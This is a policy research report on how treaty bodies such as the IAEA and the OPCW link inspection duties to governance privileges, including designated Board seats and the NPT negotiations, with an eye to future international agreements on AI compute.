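# Inspection duties and decision rights for technologically advanced states: precedents and their use for AI agreements

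## What is traded: inspection burdens and decision rights

In an international inspection, an outside body or another government checks whether a state is keeping a treaty promise. Inspectors account for nuclear material, visit chemical plants and count missiles. States with advanced technology usually have the most to inspect, and in several treaty organisations some of those states also hold decision rights that other members lack. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves seats on its governing board for the members most advanced in nuclear technology.

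In some of these arrangements, the advanced states may have accepted inspections in return for a larger say in decisions. But they may also have got the larger say because nobody could build the organisation without them, while the inspection rules came out of a separate negotiation or fell mainly on other states.

A treaty that limited or monitored the training of the most capable AI systems would fall hardest on the few states that hold most of the specialised chips, and would need their consent. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, reviewed five security arrangements and found that such agreements often give extra power to nations with advanced capabilities while also trying to represent every region. They expect designers of AI institutions to have to balance the same two aims. If advanced states accepted inspection under the older arrangements in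 exchange for decision rights, a similar offer might work for AI. Otherwise, these precedents are much less useful to a negotiator.

An *inspection burden* here means the declarations, site visits, delays and risk to secrets that a state bears when others verify its activities. A *governance privilege* is a decision right that other members lack: a reserved seat, a vote that counts for more, a veto, or the right to send inspectors.

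### Assemblies and councils

Most treaty bodies divide power between an assembly, where every member sits and usually has one vote, and a small council that steers the organisation between the assembly's sessions. A secretariat of paid staff, including inspectors, does the daily work. The IAEA had 178 members in 2024 and a Board of Governors of 35. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, had 193 members and an Executive Council of 41. In both, about one member in five sits on the council at any time.

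The IAEA Statute and *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention divide the main decisions as follows.

| Decision | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Board proposes; General Conference approves it or sends it back | Council submits; Conference adopts |
| Head of the secretariat | Board appoints, with the General Conference's approval | Conference appoints, on the Council's recommendation |
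| Breach of the rules | Board makes the finding and reports it to all members and the United Nations | Council asks the state for redress and can refer the case to the Conference or, if it is grave and urgent, straight to the United Nations |
| Inspections | Board approves each project the agency assists; the project agreement specifies the inspection terms | Secretariat negotiates verification agreements with states; Council approves them |

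The OPCW's assembly has more formal power than the IAEA's. Article VIII makes it the principal organ and obliges the Council to follow its decisions, whereas the IAEA's General Conference mostly approves or returns what the Board sends it. If the General Conference dislikes a budget, it can return it with recommendations, but the Statute gives it no power to write its own. Even at the OPCW, though, the assembly votes on a budget that the Council has submitted and appoints a director whom the Council has recommended, so a state on the Council helps decide what the assembly votes on.

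Governments probably care most about the power over breaches. After an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, the IAEA inspected, found violations and reported Iran to the UN Security Council. A series of sanctions followed, as Wasil and colleagues recount. A government that fears ending up in Iran's position, or hopes to put a rival there, has reason to want a vote on the Board.

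The value of a vote depends on the voting rule. The IAEA Board takes most decisions by a simple majority of those present and voting, so a single member can easily be outvoted. The OPCW Council decides matters of substance by two thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. On these matters, the Council's *blocking minority*, the smallest number of members that can stop a decision, is therefore 14.

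### The burdens and the privileges

A state first declares what it has and keeps records that an inspector can compare with the declaration. In the nuclear field, the accounting and inspections are called *safeguards*, and they check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. For projects that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assists, the IAEA Statute lets the agency examine the design of a facility, require operating records and call for progress reports.

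The Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material. The inspected state may send escorts, but they may not slow the inspectors down. Some treaties go further. Under START I, an arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), each side kept inspectors around the clock at certain of the other's facilities, where they checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item limited by the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention adds the *challenge inspection*, which one party requests because it suspects another of a breach. According to Wasil and colleagues, such an inspection can take place within 12 hours of notification, and the state concerned has no right to refuse it.

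The risk that an inspection will expose secrets is harder to measure than the days lost to a visit. Treaty drafters have tried to limit this risk. IAEA staff may not disclose industrial secrets they learn on duty, and *Article VIII* requires the OPCW to verify in "the least intrusive manner possible" and to ask only for the data it needs. Such assurances do not always persuade states. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it was concerned about proprietary information.

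Membership dues are separate from the inspection burden. Both organisations base them on the United Nations scale of assessments, so a rich state pays a large share whether or not an inspector ever visits it.

A reserved seat is the mildest form of privilege. A *designated seat* goes to a state that meets some criterion, such as technical advancement, while an *elected seat* goes to the winner of a vote of all members, usually within regional quotas. The holder of a designated seat may still have only one vote, like the other seat holders, but it keeps its seat permanently or nearly so. It does not have to campaign, and it is present when a case against it comes up.

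Weighted voting is most common in organisations where members contribute money. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough research note, estimates that after the Second World War about 20% of intergovernmental organisations weighted their members' votes, while about 45% used majority voting and 35% required unanimity. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) weights votes by a formula that measures the size of a member's economy. Amending its rules requires 85% of the votes, so any member with more than 15% can block an amendment alone, and only the United States has that many. A member can therefore hold a veto through its share of the votes as well as through an explicit clause, like the one that gives the five permanent members of the Security Council theirs.

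The right to send inspectors is a privilege only if some members lack it. Under START I both parties had it, so neither was privileged. Under the Antarctic Treaty only parties with consultative status, which lets them take part in decisions, have it.

### Rules about what a state is, and rules about what it does

A *status-based rule* gives a state duties or rights because a treaty names it or because it belongs to a treaty category. The permanent seats on the Security Council are the clearest example, because the UN Charter lists their five holders by name. Such rules are simple to apply but very hard to update. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal observed in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that Japan and Germany played modest roles in the United Nations because they had been unable to reverse a 1944–45 decision that kept them off the Council.

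An *activity-based rule* attaches duties or rights to what a state does. Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, for example, any state, large or small, receives inspectors if it hosts an assisted project. Such a rule adjusts automatically as activities move from one country to another, but a state can avoid it by keeping an activity just below the threshold or splitting it into parts. Some rules mix the two types. The criterion "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" ranks states by what they do, but the resulting right belongs to the state as a whole and covers every decision the Board takes.

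Proposals for AI agreements often rely on a *compute threshold*, an amount of computation or number of AI chips above which an agreement's duties apply. The European Union's AI Act, a domestic law with no international inspectors, already uses one. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training (the process that produces the model from data) took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, or ten trillion trillion. An inspector under an international agreement would probably start by comparing the number of chips in a data centre with the number that the state declared. But the same chips can carry out a permitted training run or a forbidden one, so the inspector would also want evidence of how they were used, such as power consumption and computing logs, and perhaps the results of tests on the finished model. Each step brings the inspector closer to the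 training methods and model *weights* (the learned numbers that make a model work) that companies guard most closely.

A compute threshold is formally activity-based, but it may single out almost the same states as a list of names would, because few countries host training runs large enough to meet it. A *high-compute state* is one whose territory or companies hold AI computing capacity well above the threshold.

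### Three ways to link a privilege to a burden

Suppose a state has a reserved council seat and also receives many inspectors. The two facts can be related in three ways.

- The link is *conditional* if the law makes the privilege depend on the burden. A state that stops accepting inspection loses the seat.
- The two have a *common cause* if both follow from the same underlying capability. A large nuclear industry brings a state the seat and also gives inspectors more to visit, but neither rule mentions the other.
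- There is *no link* if the privilege and the burden have separate origins, or if the privileged states do not carry the heavier burden in the first place.

Each precedent in the sections below falls under one of these headings, depending mainly on what would happen to the privilege if the state refused the burden. Negotiating history also matters, since governments can strike a bargain and leave it out of the text. A conditional clause is better evidence because treaty drafters know how to write one. For example, both the IAEA and the OPCW make a decision right conditional on a financial burden by taking away the vote of a member whose unpaid dues reach two years' worth of contributions, unless the assembly excuses it.

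The IAEA Statute also allows the General Conference, by a two-thirds vote and on the Board's recommendation, to suspend the rights of a member that persistently violates the Statute or an agreement made under it. This is closer to the case at issue, because such an agreement may require inspection. But the clause applies to every member and to all the rights of membership, so it does not make any member's extra rights conditional on extra inspection.

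### Why unequal members get unequal control

The standard theoretical account of such privileges comes from Koremenos and colleagues, who assume that states design institutions deliberately to serve their own goals. From this they derive the conjecture that control over an institution becomes more unequal as members' contributions become more unequal. Some states contribute more, either because they pay more or because the institution cannot succeed without their cooperation. They demand more control, and the other states grant it to keep them in. The paper's main example is again the Security Council, whose permanent members had the military and financial strength that enforcement would need.

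The paper cites the *Shapley value* for support. This is a formula from game theory that divides a joint gain according to what each player adds. Suppose an agreement among three states, A, B and C, works only if A and at least one of the others join. Each state's share is the fraction of possible joining orders in which its arrival makes the agreement work. A's arrival does so in four of the six orders, and B's and C's in one each, so A gets two thirds of the gain and the others get a sixth each.

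A gets its two thirds because it is indispensable, and the calculation does not include whether A admits inspectors. If the agreement is worth having because A accepts inspection, the conjecture describes a trade of privilege for burden. If A is indispensable for its money or technology, it can have the privilege while only B and C bear the burden of inspection. The conjecture fits both cases, so finding advanced states in reserved seats does not show that they accepted inspection in exchange.

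The original evidence was thin. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001), a companion article that reviewed the project's eight case studies, reported that only one had addressed this conjecture and called its support modest. In that case, the European Payments Union of 1950, the United States supplied the hard currency and obtained a managing board that decided by majority, which it expected to discipline European economic policy. The European governments limited the board's authority and kept a veto over its decisions through a separate organisation. The United States, the largest contributor, therefore gained influence in return for its money, but less than it wanted.

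Weaker states also bargain. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that the more unequal in power an organisation's founding members were, the more likely its treaty was to contain safeguards such as vetoes and exit clauses. It quotes an adviser to the US State Department who reasoned that small states' freedom to leave would restrain the states with more voting power. Privileges for stronger states may therefore come with protections for the others, and an account of what is traded should include both.

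### Two senses of legitimacy

Legitimacy in this field usually means acceptance of a body's right to rule, but it can also mean the reasons that would justify that acceptance. Researchers can measure acceptance by asking people or by watching whether states comply. Forethought cites a survey of people who work at international organisations, in which perceived legitimacy rose with regional membership, access for non-state groups and deliberative diplomacy. Showing that acceptance is justified requires an argument. The IAEA Statute, for example, bases the agency on the sovereign equality of all its members but reserves seats for the most advanced. Anyone who defends both provisions has to explain why expertise, or exposure to inspection, entitles a state to a more secure seat than other members have.

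States can accept a division of decision rights even when it is poorly justified. When the World Bank tied votes to ownership shares, the shares roughly matched what each member paid in, which gave some justification for the division. According to an assessment that Forethought quotes, some large shareholders, especially the United States, now have influence out of proportion to their contributions. Developing countries complain that the Bank under-represents them, but they have remained members.

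## Designated seats on the IAEA Board of Governors

The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its Board of Governors for members with advanced nuclear technology, and it also inspects nuclear plants. If any treaty body gave states reserved seats in return for accepting inspection, it would most likely be the IAEA.

### How Article VI fills the seats

Article VI of the IAEA Statute provides two routes onto the Board, the first of which is designation by the outgoing Board. At least sixty days before the annual General Conference, the outgoing Board designates the ten IAEA members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a test that also counts their output of source materials (unenriched uranium and thorium). If any of eight areas has none of the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member in that area. The eight areas are North America, Latin America, Western Europe,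 Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East.

The Statute sets no total for these seats. There are 13 because the ten most advanced members come from five of the eight areas, and each of the other three areas gets one seat. If the ten came from only four areas, there would be 14 designated members and a Board of 36.

The second route is election by the General Conference, which fills 22 seats. Twenty follow a quota by area: five for Latin America, four each for Western Europe and Africa, three for Eastern Europe, two for the Middle East and South Asia, one for South East Asia and the Pacific, and one for the Far East. Each of the other two seats can go to any area within a set group. Elected members serve for two years, and a state in one of the twenty quota seats cannot stand in the same category for the next term.

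Designated members serve one-year terms, but the Board can designate the same state every year. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026), a history drawn from the agency's archives, lists the Boards of 1957, 1963 and 1973. Nine of the ten states designated as most advanced in 1957 appear in all three. In 1969 the United States itself called the holders of such seats "de facto permanent members". Designated members also sit on the outgoing Board, which makes the designations, so they help designate themselves. The Statute gives no measure of advancement that an outsider could use to challenge the result.

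### The negotiation of 1955–56

The United States negotiated a first draft of the Statute with seven other governments and sent it to 84 states in August 1955. This draft would have given the Board 16 members, with five seats for the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, five for other principal producers and contributors, and six for states elected by the General Conference. Israel commented that no major international organisation chose its governing body by such a "tortuous" method.

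Twelve states revised the draft in Washington in early 1956. Most of them accepted that the largest contributors should have designated seats, but the second group of five was controversial. Burma feared a "monopoly" by some countries, and Denmark feared a new division of nations into unequal groups. Belgium, then one of the main uranium producers, replied that there would be no agency without the producers and that they should have seats "as a right accruing to them as producers". Egypt responded to such claims by arguing that if superiority in atomic energy was to be the test, the countries that claimed it should have to prove it.

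India's delegate objected more fundamentally that a few industrially advanced countries were likely to dominate the Board, and that this would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" the world had known. India also proposed dividing the world into eight geographical areas, and the working group adopted a version of this division.

The final text provided for 23 members, 13 designated and ten elected. The first draft would have given a state its seat for supplying the agency with material or assistance, but the final text gave most of the designated seats to the states with the most advanced technology, whether or not they shared any of it. Only three designated seats still depended on production or assistance alone. Two were for "other producers", which the Statute named as Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, and one was for a supplier of technical assistance. Holders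 of these three seats had to give them up after a year.

Eighty-six states met in New York in September and October 1956 to adopt the Statute. The twelve negotiators and their allies resisted any change to what they called a "delicate balance". The Philippines proposed turning the three lesser designated seats into elected ones, but did not press for a vote. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked for a guarantee of two elected seats for Africa and the Middle East, which then formed a single area. According to a later South African account, that amendment failed on a tied vote.

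### The first Board

| Route to the seat | Seats | Members after the 1957 General Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Five most advanced | 5 | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| Most advanced in each remaining area | 5 | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
| Other producers of source material | 2 | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
| Supplier of technical assistance | 1 | Sweden |
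| Elected | 10 | Argentina, Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Italy, Korea, Pakistan, Peru, Romania, Turkey |

Eleven of the twelve states that had negotiated the text in Washington received designated seats. The Statute named the twelfth, Belgium, as one of the producers eligible for a later turn. There was no outgoing Board to make the first designations, so the 18-member Preparatory Commission made them. All twelve states sat on the Commission and so helped apply to themselves a criterion they had helped write.

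The Statute also names the five states at the top of the table in its conditions for coming into force. It needed ratification by 18 states, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. This clause is good evidence for the explanation Koremenos and colleagues would give, that states get more control when an institution cannot work without them. Belgium's argument has the same form. It did describe an exchange, but Belgium offered uranium for its seat.

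### Designated members and inspection

The criterion in Article VI does not mention inspection, and under the original rules the agency would mainly have inspected states other than the designated members. Article XII gave the agency the right to inspect projects that it assisted and arrangements where the parties asked for safeguards. The text refers throughout to the "recipient State". A country that supplied technology and needed no help from the agency could hold a designated seat without being inspected.

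Inspection became a much larger burden only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. The NPT requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. By then, designated seats were more than ten years old. The Philippines remarked in 1977 that the negotiators of Article VI of the IAEA Statute could not have known how extensive the NPT's safeguards would become. The states that negotiated the seats in 1956 therefore could not have been offering them in exchange for accepting those safeguards.

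The treaty also gave the designated members different inspection obligations. Canada, Japan and Australia must open all their nuclear material to inspection. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China hold the same kind of seat, but the treaty does not require them to accept safeguards because it recognises them as nuclear-weapon states.

India is even harder to reconcile with the supposed bargain. It has held a designated seat since 1957, although it has never joined the NPT and exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Inspectors visit only the facilities that India has agreed to place under safeguards. India did not lose its seat for staying outside the treaty or for testing a device.

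South Africa did lose its seat, and the dispute shows that its opponents thought the holder should represent its region and cooperate with it. The Board had designated South Africa since 1957 as the most advanced member in its area. In September 1976 the General Conference asked the Board to review this practice. The resolution, the IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), objected that the apartheid government could not represent Africa and had no nuclear cooperation with the rest of the continent. It did not mention safeguards. South Africa replied, in the IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976), that the Board's mandate was "absolutely clear" and required it to designate the most advanced members. South Africa had a strong case on the wording of Article VI, but the Board removed it in 1977.

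Egypt almost certainly took the designated seat. The General Conference had elected Egypt in 1976 to a floating seat until 1978 (IAEA, *Election of Members to the Board of Governors*, 1976), but a 1977 decision gave that seat to Senegal (IAEA, *Election of Members to the Board of Governors*, 1977). A conference paper on the 1977 election still counted Egypt among 22 states that already had places on the next Board (IAEA, 1977). Ten of the 22 must have been the other states elected in 1976, so the remaining 12, including Egypt, must have held the 12 designated seats.

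South Africa's inspection record at the time was mixed. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eleventh Plenary Meeting* (1980) covers a debate of December 1979 in which the Director General described it. The agency had applied safeguards to the country's only operating reactor since 1965 and had an agreement covering two power plants under construction. It had not even discussed safeguards for the pilot enrichment plant, which was already running. (Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and at high levels the product can be used in a bomb.)

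At the 1976 IAEA conference, a delegate who objected to South Africa's permanent place on the Board also urged the country to sign the NPT. The delegate welcomed its stated plan to put its enrichment plants under safeguards, but did not suggest that this would let South Africa keep its seat. Sudan later explained South Africa's removal from the Board by saying that it was unfit to represent Africa permanently.

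The 1979 debate went further, because Nigeria proposed rejecting the South African delegation's credentials, which would exclude it from the conference. Pakistan supported the proposal and said that letting South Africa stay to keep it bound by its obligations would mean giving in to blackmail. The United States argued that rejection would undermine efforts to get all countries, including South Africa, to accept safeguards. The conference excluded the delegation by 49 votes to 24, with nine abstentions. The American argument treated participation as an inducement to accept inspection, but it concerned ordinary membership rights and came two years after South Africa had lost its designated seat on the Board.

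South Africa's exclusion from the Board did not bring its uninspected plants under inspection in the years that followed. An IAEA paper of 1984 recorded that the UN General Assembly had again demanded that South Africa open all its installations. The Director General wrote in December 1984 and July 1985 offering to conclude the necessary agreements, but had received no reply, according to an IAEA report of 1985. South Africa had also kept its pilot plant closed to inspectors while it was on the Board, so the seat had given the agency little leverage.

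South Africa eventually returned. MyPressportal's *South Africa successfully concludes its term as Chair* (2017) describes it as a designated member that had just chaired the Board for a year. Morocco's ambassador had told the General Conference in 1996 that the African group welcomed South Africa back once apartheid ended. The return is weaker evidence than the removal because South Africa had also joined the NPT in 1991, so a government could have supported its return for that reason or because apartheid had ended.

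States once considered making acceptance of inspection count towards a designated seat. Starting in 1995, an expert group open to all members worked on criteria for designation, and its list appears in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997). Most of the criteria measure capability: the number of reactors, enrichment capacity, uranium production, research budgets and patents. The last heading is "Safeguards and Non-Proliferation", with indicators such as membership of the NPT and a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The experts disagreed about whether to include this heading, so the list shows it with a question mark.

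The list would have been only a guideline. The experts could not agree on how to weight its items, and the wider package it was part of failed. If the Board had required a comprehensive agreement, India and the five nuclear-weapon states would not have met that requirement, and their votes for it would have been hard to win.

On this evidence, the seats are not conditional on inspection. Members such as Canada and Japan both hold seats and undergo inspections because they have large nuclear industries. India and the nuclear-weapon states also hold seats because of their nuclear technology, but they do not bear the full burden of inspection.

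### What the designated members can block

The designated members' collective power depends on the voting rule. The Board decides by simple majority, except that the Statute requires two thirds of those present and voting for decisions on the amount of the agency's budget. The Board can also decide, by simple majority, to require two thirds for other matters.

If all 35 members vote, a two-thirds majority is 24 votes, so 12 votes against are enough to block a decision. The 13 designated members could therefore block a budget by themselves, with one vote more than they need. Abstentions lower the requirement. If five members abstain, a decision needs 20 votes and 11 can block it.

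The calculation gives different results for Boards of other sizes.

| Board | Members | Designated | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority | Blocking minority under the two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 23 | 13 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 1963 | 25 | 13 | 13 | 17 | 9 |
| 1973 | 34 | 12 | 18 | 23 | 12 |
| Since 1984 | 35 | 13 | 18 | 24 | 12 |
| Under the 1999 amendment | 43 | 18 | 22 | 29 | 15 |

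The vote counts supported India's warning about domination. On the first Board, the designated members could have passed any resolution that needed a simple majority by themselves, and in 1963 they still had exactly the 13 votes required. They lost this majority with the enlargement agreed in 1970, but kept enough votes to block decisions that need a two-thirds majority. A finding that a state has broken its safeguards agreement needs only a simple majority. Today the designated members can neither secure such a finding on their own nor prevent one, because it takes 18 votes when every member votes and the other members have 22.

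In practice, the 13 designated members, which include the United States, Russia, China and India, rarely have a common interest. During the Cold War, the Board divided by alliance rather than by type of seat. In 1961 the Soviet Union complained of an "automatic voting majority" of the Western powers and their allies.

Some governments did count votes, though. When Spain proposed a larger Board in 1985, Belgium supported the plan partly because it would preserve the "blocking third". Belgium said no reform had any chance without this. It may have been thinking of the Western states rather than the designated members as a class. Western Europe and North America then had ten seats, and Japan and Australia brought the total to 12, exactly the blocking minority.

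For an individual state, the near-permanence of a designated seat is probably worth more than a share in a blocking minority.

### China's seat and the dispute over elected seats

African states had difficulty winning seats on the Board from the first election in 1957, when the General Conference gave Egypt the elected seat for Africa and the Middle East but rejected Morocco for a floating one. Some states believed that a gentleman's agreement had promised the area that second seat. In 1961 the General Conference approved two more elected seats to correct the problem, but at the same session it again failed to elect an African state. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which a few members called "second-class membership". The two extra seats came into existence in 1963.

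A longer dispute started in 1977, four years after a further enlargement of the Board took effect. Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for three more elected seats for Africa and two more for the Middle East and South Asia. Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members, or 23%, but only 15% of the Board's seats. The Middle East and South Asia had 16 members, or just under 15%, but 10% of the seats. Pakistan added that states in these two areas waited more than nine years on average for a turn on the Board, compared with less than six elsewhere.

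The United States replied that technological advancement and financial support should count alongside geography. This would have extended the reasoning behind the designated seats to the elected ones, and Bangladesh mocked it as a new definition of equitable geographical distribution. Niger thought it absurd that areas containing the principal uranium producers should have so little voice. The proposers could not win with the two areas' votes alone. An amendment to the Statute needed a two-thirds majority, and as one speaker pointed out in an IAEA debate that year, the two areas had 41 of the 110 members, less than half.

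In 1978 they reduced their request to one extra seat for each area, but there was still no consensus. Senegal reminded those who insisted on unanimity that the General Conference had adopted the previous enlargement by a vote. Each year the conference asked for more consultations. By 1981 the United States, Canada and several others were saying the Board did not need to grow.

The People's Republic of China joined the agency in 1984. The Board recommended "unanimously and even without any discussion" raising the number of "most advanced" members from nine to ten so that China could have a designated seat. The General Conference approved the amendment that year. It did not enter into force until 1990, but China has sat on the Board as a designated member since 1984.

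China had a large nuclear programme and nuclear weapons, and governments treated its technology as entitling it to the seat. The Board held no discussion and did not publicly ask for inspection in return, though there may have been private talks beforehand. The members had created a designated seat in a few months, after refusing for seven years to add elected ones. Canada then questioned whether it was proper to reopen the issue of elected seats so soon after the Board had agreed to add a seat for China.

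Proposals continued for another 15 years. Spain and Italy each suggested a Board of 44, and a working group tested six formulas for dividing the seats, based on factors such as population, nuclear power development and financial contributions. In 1988 the group concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. The deadlock ended in October 1999, when the General Conference adopted a Japanese proposal, with a late change from Slovenia, that would expand the Board from 35 members to 43.

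The campaign had been about elected seats, but five of the eight new seats would be designated. The number of designated seats would rise from 13 to 18 and the number of elected seats from 22 to 25, increasing the designated share of the Board from 37% to 42%.

The amendment is still not in force. One of two unmet conditions is that two thirds of all members must accept it, and by 2025 only 68 of the required 120 had done so. The required number rises as new states join, and it grew from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, or by about four every three years. Acceptances have grown by only one a year since 2017, so at these rates the amendment will never enter into force.

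The other condition is a list that assigns every member to one of the eight areas. The Board must adopt it and the General Conference must confirm it, each by 90% of those voting. The main obstacle has been Arab members' refusal to accept Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a comprehensive peace. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft list existed, some said that even the existence of one would be too sensitive, and others said there were several.

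### The members left outside

Egypt complained in 1983 that a shrinking share of IAEA members had seats on the Board. In 1957, 23 of 60 members (38%) had a seat. The share was about a third in both 1963 (25 of 75) and 1973 (34 of 103), and it is now 19% (35 of about 180). The 1999 amendment would raise it only to 24% if it took effect now.

The inequality is much larger than the average suggests. A designated member always has a seat, whereas each state eligible for the elected seats would serve about two years in every 14 if those seats rotated evenly.

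Twelve member states cannot stand for election to the Board because no area group has admitted them. The agency calls them *arealess states*. The Statute provides for elections by area, but neither it nor the secretariat assigns states to areas. Each area group decides which states to admit and has no duty to admit any. Israel foresaw a related problem at the first Board election. Its delegate protested that a governor from an Arab state would never represent Israel's interests, according to JTA's *Israel Protests Naming of Egyptian to Atomic Energy Organization*.

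Kazakhstan belonged to no area group for more than thirty years, although it mines more uranium than any other country and says that it has fully met its obligations as a member. In 2025 it announced that it would compete with the Philippines for the Far East's elected seat. This led to negotiations on the floor of the General Conference, and the Far East group agreed to admit both Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless someone objected before the Board's November meeting. Kazakhstan has since joined. Mayhew notes that 12 other states were still waiting in September 2026. They have the duties of membership but no way to gain a decision right that most other members hold at least in turn.

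### The defence of designated seats

In 1969, Italy's delegate gave the best statement of the case for designated seats. The delegate said that, under the philosophy of the Statute, geographical representation had to be combined with the need for the most advanced states to take part "directly and continuously" in the agency's work. India, which had by then held a designated seat for twelve years, welcomed this account.

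Continuity is an advantage on a technical board. Safeguards cases and budgets run for many years, and a state that serves for two years in every 14 has little time to build a specialist delegation. The states with the largest nuclear programmes also have the most experts to send. In 1987 the United States also warned that a larger Board of 44 members would cost more and have more difficulty reaching consensus.

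These arguments support keeping some experienced members on the Board. They would still hold if someone other than the outgoing Board chose those members, or if the criterion were measured. In 1982 Spain proposed designating the states with the most nuclear generating capacity, based on figures the agency had verified. This would have kept the expertise and met Egypt's old demand for proof. Since 2015 Iran has focused on the method of selection, attacking the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states. In reply, the United Kingdom has defended the Board's authority, and the United States has pointed to the 1999 amendment as the proper route to change.

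Belgium's argument that the agency could not exist without its suppliers' material was strongest in 1956, when governments expected the agency to distribute uranium. The enlargement agreed in 1970 abolished the separate seats for producers. Production of source materials still counts towards being "most advanced", but the most advanced states no longer have to supply the agency with anything to keep their seats.

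## Industrial states and inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

West Germany and Italy held designated seats by 1973. Unlike the first such seats, theirs came after the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which both states had by then signed but not ratified. Ratification would open their entire civilian nuclear industries to inspectors. If the IAEA's members ever traded seats for inspection, they most likely did so with these two states.

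### Full safeguards for some, none for others

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet this definition, and the fixed date means no others can. All other parties must accept full safeguards on their nuclear material, including material they control abroad. The five nuclear-weapon states must not export nuclear material to those countries unless it is under safeguards, but the treaty does not require them to admit inspectors at home.

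The treaty does not require inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states because they never promised to keep their nuclear material out of weapons, which is the promise inspectors check. But this did little to reassure West German reactor builders, who would have inspectors in their plants while their American competitors had none.

In 1967, Sweden and India tried to make the duties more equal. Sweden proposed that the weapon states gradually open their peaceful nuclear activities to the IAEA, and India demanded international controls on all parties. The American and Soviet delegates, who jointly chaired the negotiations, shelved Sweden's proposal and found India's demand unacceptable. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency describes these events in a formerly confidential internal history (ACDA 2025).

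All states without nuclear weapons have the same legal duty, but the burden depends on each state's nuclear activities. According to the IAEA, by mid-2025, 99 of the roughly 183 states with full safeguards agreements had a protocol that reduces reporting and inspection for countries with little or no nuclear material. The burden therefore falls mainly on countries with large nuclear industries, such as Japan and Canada.

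In return, the NPT recognised the right of states without nuclear weapons to peaceful nuclear technology and obliged all parties to negotiate on disarmament. Neither promise gave industrial states a decision right that other parties lacked. When the states without nuclear weapons held a conference in 1968, the US government told its delegates to argue that the articles on peaceful technology heavily favoured those states. It also told the delegates that it would not widely share information on some subjects, including uranium enrichment techniques.

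### The objections

The American embassy in Bonn thought "raging" was not too strong a word for the West German debate over the treaty in February 1967 (Hughes, 1967). *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Hughes's intelligence report to the US Secretary of State, now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, describes two commercial fears. One was that foreign inspectors might carry out industrial espionage. The other was that the Soviet Union might hinder West German research by alleging that civilian projects had a secret military purpose.

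The report judged that the deepest objections were political. A US briefing paper, *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (National Security Archive, April 1967), reached a similar view. West Germany had renounced the national production of nuclear weapons in 1954, but it was reluctant to give up access to them permanently without progress towards reunification, which the Soviet Union opposed. If this was the main objection, no change to the inspection rules could have fully met it. But the commercial fears were not just a pretext. According to a cable to Australia's Department of External Affairs, Ramisch, who was explaining his country's position to Australian diplomats, contradicted a West German ambassador who said industrial espionage was no longer an issue.

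West Germany and Italy also worried that the NPT might give French industry a commercial advantage. Both belonged to Euratom, the European nuclear authority, which had its own inspectors. France was the only one of Euratom's six members with nuclear weapons, so the NPT would treat it differently from the other five. West Germany and Italy feared that the treaty would wreck Euratom and that France might then escape Euratom's inspections too. According to a summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, British diplomats heard related worries in all six Euratom capitals that the IAEA might absorb Euratom's powers and expose industry to spying by inspectors from the weapon states.

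Japan thought that the IAEA's existing safeguards were too intrusive and would endanger the development of its nuclear industry. Like West Germany and Italy, it also objected to a treaty of unlimited duration. The negotiators conceded a conference after 25 years to decide on an extension. (In 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent.)

Italy, with West German support, also sought more control over when the treaty would take effect by proposing to double the number of ratifications needed and require that they include the countries with advanced civil nuclear industries. This would have given those countries leverage like that which the IAEA Statute gave five named states in 1956. The United States and the Soviet Union rejected such proposals because they would have delayed the treaty. According to the IAEA's *The spread of international safeguards*, the treaty came into force on 5 March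 1970 after 43 states had ratified it. West Germany, Italy and Japan had not ratified it by then.

West Germany still had some leverage. The Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, privately told his American counterpart, William Foster, that it was essential for West Germany to join the treaty before the weapon states finished ratifying it. West Germany signed in November 1969, and the two superpowers completed ratification in March 1970.

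### Making inspection easier to accept

The dispute over Euratom held up the treaty for months. In September 1967, Roshchin gave Foster a draft that allowed states to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other states". The draft did not mention Euratom, but both men understood that it would allow Euratom to negotiate on behalf of its members. Washington then had to persuade its allies. When the two superpowers presented a complete treaty in January 1968, the American delegate, Adrian Fisher, explained that the IAEA should use existing records and safeguards to avoid duplication, provided it could still satisfy itself that nobody was diverting material.

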